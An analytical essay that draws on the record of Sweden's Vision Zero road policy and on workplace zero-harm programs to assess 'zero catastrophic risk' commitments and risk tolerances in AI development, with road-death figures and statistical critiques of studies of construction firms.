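# What the record of zero-harm programs implies for "zero catastrophic risk" aims in AI development

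## What zero aims and risk tolerances are

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, have to take a position on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large harm such as mass death or a loss of human control over AI. They can say that no catastrophe is acceptable, say how much risk of one is acceptable, or do both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, leaned towards the first in October 2026. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reported that he refused to accept catastrophic risk but asked the world to accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits.

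Road authorities and employers have faced the same choice for decades. Many adopted a zero aim, a standing commitment to treat any death or serious harm as unacceptable, with or without a deadline for reaching zero. Other industries, such as nuclear power, set numerical limits on risk.

### Where zero aims came from

The best-known zero aim is Vision Zero, the road safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted by a large majority in October 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody will die or be seriously injured within the road transport system (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999, *Vision Zero*). Claes Tingvall, then in charge of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration, played a decisive part in creating the policy. *How dreams can become reality*, by the engineering consultancy ÅF, traces his thinking to a 1995 crash in southern Stockholm. Five young people died when their car aquaplaned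 on the E4 motorway and slid until its roof struck a concrete foundation. Cars often skid on wet roads, but the concrete was a hazard that people had put there.

Vision Zero rests on a factual premise and on the ethical claim that nobody may trade safety for mobility. Swedish planners had relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on a life saved and weighs it against travel time and building costs, so that some number of deaths is optimal. *This is Vision Zero*, a statement by the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), presents the ethical claim as a matter of consistency, since people already took it for granted that accidents should not kill anyone in workplaces, on railways, at sea or in the air, but had not applied the same standard to roads.

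Vision Zero's factual premise is that people will keep making mistakes, so it does not try to prevent every crash. Its supporters accept more damaged cars if fewer people die. They prefer roundabouts to traffic lights even where roundabouts bring more collisions, because cars enter roundabouts slowly and the people in them are usually not seriously hurt.

If drivers are certain to make mistakes, telling them to be careful will never bring the count to zero, and most of the reduction has to come from others. The traditional view blamed road users for about 95 percent of crashes. Vision Zero gives ultimate responsibility to the "system designers", chiefly the authorities that build roads and the companies that build vehicles. Drivers must still obey the rules, but when they break them and people die, the designers have to change something. Tingvall's later chapter *Vision Zero: How It All Started*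 says the rules for road users had served as an excuse for leaving the system as it was. An AI developer that answers every case of misuse by pointing to its terms of service is in roughly the position of a road authority before 1997.

Workplaces have their own version, the zero-harm program, whose stated goal is no injuries or no accidents. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, traces strategies with names like Zero Defects and Zero Harm back to the 1960s, before Sweden adopted Vision Zero. The EU has since endorsed the Swedish name, promoting Vision Zero in its workplace safety strategy for 2021–2027, and the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization also recommend Vision Zero.

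The workplace version covers accidents and ill health in general, including injuries as minor as a cut finger, whereas Sweden had deliberately stopped worrying about minor crashes. It also tends more towards measured targets. One of the seven "golden rules" that OSHwiki reproduces from the International Social Security Association is that employers should define targets and develop programs to meet them.

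### Four things "zero" can mean

Much of the quarrel over zero aims comes from the word itself, which people use in at least four senses.

A zero aim can express a moral refusal to call any number of deaths good enough. A government that adopts zero in this sense is not forecasting that deaths will reach zero, or promising to put safety above everything else, which would require closing the roads. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), in *The Vision Zero Handbook*, compare road safety with workplace safety. Few people deny that cost limits what a workplace inspectorate can demand, yet governments seldom if ever tell one to find the economically optimal number of fatal accidents. Governments still compromise on safety, but under a zero aim each compromise counts as a temporary failing that somebody should correct when the means exist.

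Zero can also set a direction for effort. Fewer deaths are better, and the work continues even after the figures reach a respectable level. Political movements treat liberty and social justice in much the same way, as ends that a society can get closer to but never fully achieve. Tingvall and Haworth took this view of their own policy and wrote that zero was not a target for a particular date.

Zero can also be a measured result, which is best called a zero target. A plant might aim for no injuries this year, with a manager's bonus or a contractor's next job depending on it. If a worker breaks a wrist in January, the plant has missed its target and has nothing left to aim at for the next eleven months. If the plant reaches December without an injury, the people who stand to lose a bonus or a job have a reason to want any injury that month to go unrecorded.

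Finally, zero can be a factual claim that there is no risk. For any system worth running, this claim is nearly always false, and someone can refuse to accept deaths without believing it. Taken literally, the phrase "zero catastrophic risk" means that there is no such risk, but a company that uses it probably means a refusal or a direction.

A refinery shows how far apart a clean record, a forecast of no accidents and a nil risk can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refinery has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills many people, and that the chance stays the same from year to year. If p is the annual probability, the chance of n years without an explosion is

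(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 and n = 20, the chance of no disaster is 98 percent. If the refinery were ten times as dangerous, with p = 0.01, the chance would still be 82 percent, so both plants would most likely have the same clean record after twenty years. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only annual probabilities above about 14 percent. To show from the record alone that the annual risk is below one in 1,000, the owner would need about 3,000 years without a disaster.

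So zero events so far is weak evidence. A forecast of zero can be sensible even when the risk is not zero. The most likely number of explosions at the safer plant next year is none, and a planner can reasonably budget for that. But the expected number, meaning the average over many such years, is 0.001. Across 150 identical refineries running for twenty years, the expected number is three. If every manager forecast zero each year, almost all of the forecasts would be right, yet the chance of at least one explosion across the industry would be about 95 percent.

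The probability of a harm is zero only if the hazard is absent. For example, a refinery that keeps no hydrogen fluoride on site cannot release a cloud of it. When the hazard is present, safeguards reduce the probability but leave it above zero.

The formula is harder to apply to AI than to the refinery because it assumes that the same plant runs for all n years, while AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones. A developer therefore can't simply add up uneventful years with older models as evidence about the next one.

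### Risk tolerances and capability thresholds

A risk tolerance is the most risk that an organization or regulator is willing to accept. It can replace a zero aim or accompany one. Ideally, it specifies a severity of harm and the highest acceptable probability of that harm over a given period. For example, an AI developer might commit not to operate a model if the chance that it causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths exceeds one in 100,000 per year.

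The limit depends on each part of that sentence. If "per year" were changed to "per day", the developer would be allowing itself about one chance in 270 each year. Without the severity, nobody could tell whether the limit concerns a plane crash or a pandemic. The sentence also doesn't specify how many models it covers. If twenty models are each exactly at the limit, and their risks are independent, together they carry about one chance in 5,000 per year. A developer can set a tolerance for its own product without adding up these risks, but a regulator who cares about the public's total exposure has to include them all.

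A risk tolerance is a number that someone must compare with an estimate of the risk, and such estimates are hard to make for AI. Developers have therefore turned to capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, because testers can check for an ability but can't check in the same way for a one in 100,000 chance of mass death. For example, a developer might decide to restrict who can use a model and tighten security around the files that contain it once testers find that it can guide a person with no laboratory training through the production of a known dangerous pathogen.

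A threshold is convenient, but risk depends on more than a model's ability. The likelihood of a disaster also depends on how many people try to cause one, how often the safeguards fail, and what other obstacles are in the way. Suppose one company gives a model that has crossed the threshold to a few hundred vetted researchers, and another lets anyone download the same model. The risks are plainly different even though the model's ability is the same. A threshold is useful as a stand-in for a tolerance only when somebody has worked out how much risk remains after the safeguards it triggers are in place.

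### How precise a zero aim is

In *When Is a Goal Rational?*, the philosophers Edvardsson and Hansson (2005) hold that a good goal has four properties, which can be used to compare these commitments. It is precise (people can tell what the goal is), evaluable (they can find out how they are doing), approachable (they can get nearer to it) and motivating (they want to get nearer to it). Goals can have these properties to different degrees, and a goal that gives little guidance on how to act may still motivate people strongly.

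Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues use road deaths to illustrate three kinds of precision a goal can have. The goal that fewer people should die on the roads has directional precision, because road engineers know which way the number should move. The goal that nobody should die on the roads adds precision of extent, which philosophers call "completive" precision, because it fixes how far the number should fall. A goal of cutting deaths by 5 percent a year from 2020 to 2030 has a direction, an extent and a date. In practice a goal also needs to specify who is responsible, because even a goal with a clear result and date can be left without anyone responsible for meeting it.

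Vision Zero sets a clear direction. Its extent seems clear too, with one small difficulty. The goal covers both deaths and serious injuries, and it does not specify whether a year in which deaths fell but serious injuries rose would count as a success. The goal has no date. Sweden set dates separately through numerical interim targets, such as a maximum number of road deaths in a given year. Vision Zero went further than most policies in assigning responsibility by naming the system designers, but that term is loose. It clearly covers the national road authority and carmakers, but less clearly a town council or a firm whose delivery schedules push its drivers to speed.

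A zero aim for AI catastrophes scores worse than the one for road safety, starting with direction, where road safety is strongest. Swedish officials started with a count of deaths well above zero and could watch it fall. A developer whose systems have never caused a catastrophe starts at zero, so aiming for fewer gives it no guidance. It can lower the probability of a catastrophe, but then it needs some estimate of that probability, which a zero aim seemed to make unnecessary. Extent is also doubtful, because companies and laws define "catastrophic" differently. A target date makes little sense for an event that must never happen. Responsibility is divided among the company that trains a model, the businesses that build products on it, the people who use it and the state.

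Some of this vagueness may be deliberate. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues note that politicians often leave goals vague because more people can agree to them and nobody can later hold the politicians to them. A tolerance is more precise about extent and period, which makes it harder to agree to. Even a precise tolerance is useless if no one can credibly tell whether a developer is within the limit.

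### Four lessons to test

The history of zero programs offers AI developers four possible lessons. One is that people game a count when their pay or reputation depends on it. The handbook's example is English hospitals, where targets carried rewards and punishments, and managers had reason not to beat a target because they might then be given a harder one. Swedish road safety has no such rewards, so the gaming may come from the incentives rather than from the aim of zero.

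Another possibility is that an aim achieves little without the means to reach it. A city council can adopt Vision Zero in an afternoon, but rebuilding the city's junctions takes years and a great deal of money. If deaths did not fall in places that adopted the aim without doing this work, an AI company's declaration of a similar aim deserves about as much credit as the safeguards the company pays for.

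The lesson most relevant to catastrophic risk is that zero-harm programs neglect rare events. Sprains and cuts happen often enough to track monthly, but an explosion doesn't appear in the injury figures until it happens. A firm could therefore reduce its injuries every year without learning anything about whether its plant is about to explode.

The remaining lesson favors zero aims, because refusing to accept any deaths may lead engineers and officials to attempt things that a goal of 10 percent fewer deaths would never have prompted. The Swedes who took responsibility away from the driver believed they were attempting such things. If they were right, an AI developer that replaced its zero aim with a numerical risk tolerance might have a clearer rule but put less effort into meeting it.

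## Road deaths in Sweden and in American cities after zero was adopted

Sweden has aimed for zero road deaths for longer than any other country. In the mid-1990s, just before parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, about 540 people a year died in Swedish traffic. In 2025, 203 people died, the fewest since the end of the Second World War, according to *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official count by the transport statistics agency Trafikanalys. But deaths were already falling before 1997, and they have also fallen in countries that never adopted a zero aim.

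### Swedish deaths since the 1990s

| Year | Road deaths | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | 541 | Just before Vision Zero |
| 2000 | 591 | |
| 2010 | 266 | Count excludes suicides from this year on |
| 2011 | 319 | |
| 2016 | 270 | |
| 2018 | 324 | |
| 2019 | 221 | |
| 2020 | 204 | Pandemic; interim target of at most 220 |
| 2021 | 210 | Pandemic |
| 2022 | 227 | |
| 2023 | 229 | |
| 2024 | 213 | |
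| 2025 | 203 | |

The figures for the mid-1990s and 2016 come from the World Economic Forum's *Sweden has a plan to end all traffic accident deaths* (2018). Most of those from 2000 to 2020 come from the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021). The World Economic Forum's article wrongly gives 2020 as Sweden's deadline for reaching zero. The aim never had a date, and 2020 was the year of an interim target.

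Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022*, put road suicides at 25 to 35 a year over the past decade. Adding 30 to the 2010 figure gives just under 300 deaths, still half the number in 2000, so this change explains a small part of the fall.

The number of deaths also varies by chance from year to year. If deaths happen independently of one another and the expected number in a year is N, the actual count has a standard deviation of √N. For N = 220 that is about 15, so the count would fall between roughly 190 and 250 in nineteen years out of twenty. Hurtig and colleagues likewise allow for random variation of up to 15 percent. The "record" year of 2025 had one fewer death than 2020, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

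Road deaths in Sweden fell from 324 in 2018 to 221 in 2019, a drop of more than four standard deviations, which is too large to be chance alone. Yet Sweden had the same zero aim and almost the same roads and cars in both years. SAFER's *The result of the traffic safety work in Sweden 2019* (2020), a summary from a Swedish traffic research center, describes swings like this as very difficult to explain. When a one-year change of 103 deaths is this hard to explain, we can infer little from a change of 10 or 20.

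Road safety is even harder to judge in small places, where a single year's death count can be misleading. The island county of Gotland had no road deaths in 2025, but its death rate per inhabitant over the past ten years is among the four highest of any Swedish county.

### The interim targets

Sweden set no deadline for reaching zero road deaths, but it did set numerical interim targets with dates. It missed the first, for 2007. Around then, about 440 people a year were still dying on its roads, a drop of less than a fifth from the mid-1990s.

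In 2009 Sweden's parliament set a new ceiling of 220 road deaths for 2020, half the level around 2007. Swedish agencies disagree about whether the country met it. Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft of the Swedish Transport Administration, which builds and runs the national roads, counted it as met in *Government Status Report, Sweden 2023* (2023) because 204 people died in 2020. Transport Analysis, the statistics agency, used the average for 2018 to 2020, about 250 deaths a year, and judged the country still 11 percent short in *Follow-up of transport policy objectives 2021* (2020).

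Both verdicts are defensible. Sweden was under the ceiling in 2020, the target year. But traffic fell by 7 percent that year, the first of the pandemic, and deaths in 2019 had been one above the ceiling. Averaging across years reduces the influence of luck, but it also lets one very bad year, 2018, raise the figure. A regulator that sets a numerical limit on AI risk would face the same dispute unless it decided in advance how to judge compliance.

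Sweden's current interim target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, half the 2017–2019 average of 266. An EU goal implies a stricter limit of 110 for Sweden, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025). Sweden is unlikely to reach either at its recent pace. Deaths fell by just over 3 percent a year from 2011 to 2025 and now have to fall by more than 8 percent a year, according to *WHO* (2026), an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. Sweden had 128 deaths from January to August 2026, according to preliminary figures. That is 14 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, but the difference of about 21 deaths could be due to chance.

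Vision Zero also covers serious injuries, which seem to have increased. Deaths fell from an average of 266 in 2017–2019 to 229 in 2023, but serious injuries rose from 3,700 to 4,300 in official figures published by Via TT. The 2030 target for serious injuries is 2,800.

The trend in serious injuries depends on who counts them. The European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) shows a 45 percent fall between 2012 and 2021, and its totals match those in police reports. Analysts produce the higher figures by using police and hospital data to estimate how many people will have a lasting impairment. Losing the outer joint of a ring finger is a 2 percent impairment, which is enough to count as a serious injury. Two honest agencies can therefore report opposite trends for the same roads. Sweden's aim also covers deaths, which are easier to measure.

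### What brought deaths down

Between 2000 and 2010, road deaths in Sweden fell by 55 percent, even though the number of crashes that injured someone rose by about 5 percent. The designers of Vision Zero had wanted to reduce deaths even if crashes continued.

The preference for roundabouts shows how the choice of what to count changes what engineers build. Suppose, with invented figures, that a junction with traffic lights has ten crashes a year, and one in 100 is fatal. A roundabout in the same place would have fifteen crashes a year, but only one in 1,000 would be fatal. An engineer whose job is to prevent crashes would keep the lights, while one whose job is to prevent deaths would build the roundabout, because it would reduce the expected rate of fatal crashes from one every ten years to about one every 67.

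Crashes are more severe at higher speeds because a car's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A car at 50 km/h has nearly three times the energy of the same car at 30 km/h. For the same reason, Swedish engineers turned against wide, straight roads. Extra width prevents some crashes by giving drivers room to recover from a mistake, but drivers also go faster, which makes the remaining crashes worse.

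On faster roads the most important measure was the median barrier, often a steel cable on posts, which keeps cars from crossing into oncoming traffic. Roads with such barriers carried about 30 percent of the traffic on national roads with limits above 80 km/h in 1996 and 85 percent by 2022. Sweden got a lot of protection from modest rebuilding, because national roads with barriers make up only 6 percent of the network's length but carry more than half of its traffic.

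Carmakers contributed seat-belt reminders. In a 2006 study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, Maria Krafft and colleagues found that 82 percent wore a belt in cars without a reminder and 99 percent in cars with one. By 2020 almost 98 percent of all drivers wore belts, but the few who didn't made up 32 percent of the car drivers who died.

Sweden has done less well on speed. Average speeds fell from about 78 to 75 km/h between 2018 and 2022, but only 54 percent of traffic on national roads kept to the limit. The 2030 target requires 80 percent.

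Rizzi and colleagues credit lower speeds, safer cars, divided roads and seat belts with a large part of the fall in deaths from 2007 to 2020. Nobody tested this with an experiment, but the mechanisms are well understood. For example, a barrier between opposing lanes should prevent head-on collisions.

Swedish agencies also track these measures every year, and they accept a measure as an indicator only if it has an established link to deaths or serious injuries. They can establish such links because hundreds of people die on the roads each year and investigators study every fatal crash. An AI developer can also count its safeguards, but it has no series of past catastrophes it can use to check whether they work.

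### How much of the fall the aim explains

The measures could have worked just as well under a less ambitious aim. One test of whether zero itself mattered is the trend before parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997. Swedish road deaths peaked at 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966. By the mid-1990s they had fallen by 59 percent without a zero aim, and by 2025 by a further 62 percent. Each fall took about thirty years, so deaths fell by an average of roughly 3 percent a year both before and after the adoption. A supporter could fairly reply that the later gains were harder, since Sweden had already taken the easy steps, such as making front seat belts compulsory in 1975.

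Britain is a useful comparison because it had no national zero aim for most of this period, although London adopted one. Allsop (2016), in *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit*, notes that British deaths also peaked in 1966, at 7,985, and then fell because the risk per kilometer dropped faster than traffic grew. By 2025 they had fallen to 1,556 (Road Safety GB, *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025*, 2026), which is 81 percent below the peak, compared with about 85 percent in Sweden. Deaths have recently fallen faster in Sweden, by 25 percent between 2016 and 2025, compared with 10 percent in Britain between 2015 and 2025.

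Countries with a zero-deaths aim also don't consistently have lower road death rates per inhabitant than countries without one. Sweden and Norway had 19 deaths per million inhabitants in 2025, the lowest rate in Europe, according to *Eesti oli liiklussurmade suhtarvult mullu Euroopa kõige ohutumate riikide seas* (2026), a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. Denmark and Switzerland had 24, and Britain's total works out at about 23. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands had 34. Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands all have some version of Vision Zero, while Switzerland is not on the usual lists of adopters.

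Sweden's record under Vision Zero can look better or worse than its neighbors', depending on the years compared. From 2012 to 2021, road deaths fell by 26 percent in Sweden and 25 percent in the EU. Since 2011, Sweden's death rate has fallen by 43 percent, against 36 percent in the World Health Organization's European region. But from 2019 to 2025, Swedish deaths fell by only 8 percent while European deaths fell by 15 percent, largely because Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2019.

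These comparisons may also understate what the Swedish aim achieved. Other countries copied Swedish methods, sometimes under the name "Safe System" to avoid the emphasis on zero, and the EU now aims for close to zero deaths by 2050. If Sweden's example helped make German roads safer, a comparison with Germany leaves out that benefit. But Swedes would have got many car safety features without the aim, because manufacturers design cars for the whole European market.

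Countries that don't aim for zero usually have some other goal. *Effectiveness of road safety targets* cites a World Health Organization count of 108 countries that had a target for reducing casualties in 2018. Sweden had both an aim of zero and numerical targets, so the closest test of what the zero aim adds would be to compare Sweden with countries that had only the targets. That comparison couldn't cleanly isolate the effect of the zero aim, because it would cover only a few dozen countries, which also differ in wealth, weather and population density.

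The Swedish record is therefore good evidence that barriers and slower traffic save lives, but only weak evidence that a country has to aim at zero to adopt them. Vision Zero may well have helped by making the road administration responsible for deaths it had previously blamed on drivers. But the fall in national road deaths isn't enough to determine how many of these measures Sweden would have adopted anyway.

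### American cities that set a date

American cities adopted the Swedish name in the 2010s, starting with New York in 2014, and several added a deadline, which Sweden had avoided. San Francisco pledged to reach zero road deaths by 2024 and Los Angeles by 2025. Neither city met its deadline.

Sweden's experience suggests that ten years was too little time to eliminate road deaths. Sweden took 26 years to raise the share of fast traffic travelling on roads with median barriers from 30 to 85 percent. New safety features in cars take 10 to 15 years to produce large benefits, because people keep their old cars, which are over-represented in serious crashes. Rizzi and colleagues forecast 185 Swedish deaths in 2030 if officials only carried out existing plans. They estimated that by 2050 about 35 people a year would still die even if Sweden used every measure it knew of, every driver was sober and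 within the speed limit, and everyone in a car wore a belt. That estimate excludes any benefit from self-driving cars. Matching the safety of train travel, one way to define "close to zero", would mean about five deaths a year.

A city council also controls much less than a national government. *Zero Traffic Deaths Isn't as Far Fetched as It Sounds* (Schmitt, 2021), an opinion piece that defends the aim, cites a RAND Corporation estimate that automatic braking and similar features would save about 10,000 American lives a year if every vehicle had them. Devices that stop drunk people from starting their cars would save another 7,000, bringing the total to nearly half of the 36,000 people who died on American roads in 2019. But federal regulators, not cities, had the power to require this equipment in all new cars, and they had not used it when Schmitt wrote. Cities more often control street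 design, but Schmitt concedes that changing streets is slow and expensive. The campaign she was working on asked for zero by 2050, which would give engineers time to rebuild most roads once.

Sweden offers a rough test of how much money and authority matter, because its national road agency and its 290 municipalities work under the same zero aim. The national agency plans, builds and maintains the roads where about two-thirds of deaths occur. In 2022, deaths were 19 percent below their 2012–2020 average on those roads, but only 1 percent below on municipal roads. In a survey of selected municipalities, only 15 percent did systematic safety work for pedestrians and cyclists at a high level, against the 70 percent that the 2030 target requires. This fits the view that an aim works through an organization with the money and authority to act on it, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because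 the municipal death count is small and varies widely (39 in 2021, 55 in 2022).

The national agency has also fallen behind its own plans. In 2021 and 2022 it added 140 kilometers of road with median barriers but lowered no speed limits to match the safety of its roads. Its program of lower limits, due to finish by 2025, may now take until 2030 and will give more weight to keeping traffic moving. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues, who support Vision Zero, write in the preface to their handbook that it has effects only when people apply it systematically. An AI company that announces a zero aim but lets commercial teams overrule its safety staff would resemble a city that adopts Vision Zero and leaves its most dangerous streets unchanged.

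A missed deadline doesn't mean that a city's program did nothing. A city that normally has 30 road deaths a year can have anywhere from about 19 to 41 by chance, so a real drop of a fifth would be indistinguishable from chance in any single year. If deaths rose by 20 percent nationally but by 5 percent in the city, the program might have saved lives even though the city badly missed its target. A missed deadline proves that the promise was wrong, but finding out whether the program helped requires comparing the city with similar cities over several years.

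### Whether zero takes money from better uses

American cities may have spent too little on their aim of zero road deaths, but the Norwegian transport researcher Rune Elvik worried that governments would spend too much. He argued in 1999 that giving road safety absolute priority would draw money away from other ways of preventing death, and that total mortality could rise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital can prevent a death for $1 million, while the cheapest remaining road project costs $10 million per death prevented. A government that moves $10 million from the hospital to the road saves one life and loses ten. This tradeoff worsens as a country gets closer to zero road deaths, because it uses up the cheaper projects first.

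Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, and two colleagues reply that Elvik attacks a position nobody holds, since a zero aim allows compromises but treats them as temporary. They distinguish two ways of setting goals. In economic policy, governments compromise before they set the goal, so they aim for a level of unemployment that fits their other plans. In criminal justice, they set the goal first and compromise afterwards, so they treat every manslaughter as one too many but don't spend the whole budget on preventing it. Vision Zero applies the second approach to road deaths.

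Swedish practice supports Hansson's view. Sweden never stopped putting a money value on road deaths, and in 2017 it estimated the cost of crashes at 2.6 percent of its national income. In 2023, the Transport Administration revised its plan for lower speed limits, deciding to make the cuts on stretches too short to affect travel times much and to study the longer stretches further. It was still trading safety against mobility 26 years after parliament adopted Vision Zero. If anything, the danger in Sweden is that the temporary compromises become permanent.

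But the reply does not remove Elvik's problem, because somebody still has to decide how much to spend. In Claes Tingvall's 1997 version of the principle, a government must always take an opportunity to save life unless a cheaper measure would give the same safety benefit. That helps a road agency choose between a barrier and a roundabout, but it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between roads and hospitals. Nor would it help an AI company decide how many engineers should work on preventing a catastrophe and how many on the smaller harms its products are already causing. The company needs some estimate of what each group would achieve, even if it regards every death as unacceptable.

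## Injury counts and comparisons of firms with zero-harm programs

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what a zero aim adds to road safety. Britain's largest construction firms look easier to compare, because they work under the same laws and only some have zero-harm programs. If these programs prevent serious injuries, firms with them should have fewer serious injuries for the same amount of building.

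### Twenty British construction firms

Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared firms with and without zero-harm programs using four years of accident data from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. They checked the websites of the 20 largest construction firms by turnover and classed nine as having signed up to some form of zero harm. The figures below come from Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique of the study by a consultancy that investigates industrial accidents and favors zero aims.

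| | Zero firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a zero program appears to make a serious accident slightly more likely, and they called this a possible "zero paradox". They also asked readers to treat the finding with caution, which is justified given the statistics.

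Dividing 7 by 6 gives a rate ratio of about 1.17, meaning 17 percent more serious accidents per pound of turnover at the zero firms. To see how much of that could be luck, treat each accident as an independent event. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

√(1/218 + 1/135) ≈ 0.11

where 218 and 135 are the total numbers of deaths and major injuries in the two groups. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.94 to 1.45. The zero firms could have been 6 percent safer than the others or 45 percent more dangerous, and the data would fit either.

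The real uncertainty is larger. Because the figures are rounded, the true ones could be 6.5 and 6.5, which would mean no difference, or 7.5 and 5.5, a ratio of 1.36. Accidents also cluster by firm, because some firms are more careful or take on riskier jobs. If firms' underlying rates typically differed from the average by 40 percent (an invented figure), the interval would widen to roughly 0.8 to 1.8.

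All four deaths occurred at firms with zero-harm programs, but this could be chance. The rates imply that those firms had about 58 percent of the turnover, so the probability that four unrelated deaths would all occur at them is 0.58⁴, or about 11 percent.

The study provides stronger evidence about large benefits than small ones. If zero-harm programs halved serious injuries, the ratio should be near 0.5, and chance alone would be very unlikely to raise it to 1.17. Other factors could still hide a benefit. Firms with dangerous work may have been more likely to adopt zero-harm programs. Turnover is also a rough substitute for hours worked, since a firm that installs expensive equipment takes in more money per hour of labor than one that lays bricks.

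Neucom's main objection is that firms don't always practise on building sites the policies they publish on their websites. It quotes a safety director at a major contractor who called his own firm's zero harm "a form of window dressing for clients". Sherratt and Dainty visited no sites, so they couldn't separate firms like his from firms that put the policy into practice. Random sorting errors of this kind make two groups look more alike than they are, whichever group is safer.

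Neucom also argues that one firm is in the wrong category. The study names no companies, but Neucom infers that three of the four deaths happened at Laing O'Rourke, whose board had signed up to a program called Mission Zero. In one case, concrete panels toppled onto a man in a Laing O'Rourke group factory. Workers there had already raised concerns, and the judge blamed the lack of a safe place or system of work. Yet John Green, who spoke for Laing O'Rourke on safety, said the projects where people died "were performing well on safety". Neucom takes this as proof that Mission Zero never reached the sites, and would count the firm as non-zero, leaving one death among the zero firms and three among the others.

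This correction is circular, because removing firms from the zero group for managing safety badly leaves only firms that manage it well. Neucom is right that the study can't show whether a sincere zero program works. It tested whether firms that announce zero have fewer serious injuries, and found no sign that they do. That result is more useful to outsiders, who know an AI company mainly by what it publishes.

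### The quarrel over what zero adds

The journal that published the study also published a wider debate about aiming for zero. In a paper also called *Vision Zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) defined the idea as the assumption that all accidents, harm and work-related diseases are preventable, and described carrying it out as a process rather than a target. In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty asked why people who believe that all accidents are preventable would not aim for zero accidents. They also asked why a program should have "zero" in its name if its supporters must keep explaining that zero isn't the goal. Workers and managers will interpret the word for themselves, some of them literally.

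A reasonable answer to the first question is that each accident may be preventable even though no firm can prevent them all, just as a careful typist could have avoided any particular typo but will still make some. The point about the name is harder to dismiss, because a program's effect depends on what employees think it means. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) raises the concern that such programs may inspire some workers but lead others to disengage from a goal they think a dangerous industry can't reach.

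Sherratt and Dainty also questioned a success story cited by supporters of zero, in which an aluminum smelter in New Zealand greatly reduced its injuries. The published account attributes the reduction to persistent use of the "hierarchy of control", the standard rule that an employer should remove a hazard if possible, guard against it if not, and rely on instructions and protective clothing only as a last resort. Safety engineers use this rule with or without a zero aim. As with Swedish median barriers, it is clear how the measures work, but uncertain how much the zero aim contributed to their adoption.

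Sidney Dekker, an academic and one of the best-known critics of zero harm, sided with Sherratt and Dainty. According to Neucom, he wrote that they had done "pretty much everything possible" to control for other differences between the firms. That overstates it, because the comparison adjusted for turnover and apparently little else. Dekker also complained that researchers can rarely isolate the effect of zero harm from everything else a company does. He is right, but the same problem applies equally to the study he praised.

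### Twenty-seven companies committed to zero

Supporters of zero have a larger study. *Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)* (Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 8,819 managers and workers at 27 companies in seven EU countries. Its interviews and workshops revealed far more about daily practice than a website could. But the companies had all committed to zero accidents, so the study had no comparison group without that commitment.

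Answers to 20 of the survey questions could be compared with a database covering more than 200 other companies and sites. Workers at the zero-harm companies gave significantly higher scores on all 11 questions about management, such as whether managers put safety first under production pressure and whether investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame. The zero-harm companies had no consistent advantage on the nine questions about workmates. This pattern is consistent with commitment starting at the top.

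But the study can't show that the commitment caused the better management, or that anyone was safer. The researchers had no control group, did not follow companies over time, and could not get reliable accident rates. They don't know how many of the companies in the database had also committed to zero. Well-run companies may be more willing to commit to zero and to let researchers study them. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite very high commitment scores as strong support for zero as a strategy, but they chose the companies for their commitment.

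The companies scored relatively low on resilience, meaning readiness to respond to unexpected events. Even firms that seem to take the goal of zero harm seriously may therefore be preparing mostly for kinds of accidents they already know. This matters more for catastrophic risk than for minor injuries.

The British study measured outcomes without examining firms' practices, and the European one examined only practices. A better study would follow firms before and after they adopted a zero-harm program, inspect their sites, and count deaths, because deaths are hard to hide. But deaths are rare. If zero-harm programs halved the death rate, researchers would need about 70 deaths in all to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The 20 British firms together had one death a year, so a study of them would take about 70 years.

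### How an injury disappears from the record

Because deaths are so rare, most firms judge safety by the recordable injury rate, which in the United States is

recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury is recordable if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid, or if the worker loses consciousness, misses days of work or has to change duties. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies use the rate to choose contractors and evaluate managers, and that it can affect their insurance premiums. A lot of money therefore depends on a rate that firms calculate from their own injury records.

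A roofer might gash his hand on a site that has gone 300 days without a recordable injury, where the company has promised each of the 20 people on his crew $500 if the site reaches a full year. If he reports the cut, the crew may lose $10,000 in bonuses, and his 19 colleagues may resent him. Although nobody has told him to lie, the easiest thing is to tape up the hand and say nothing.

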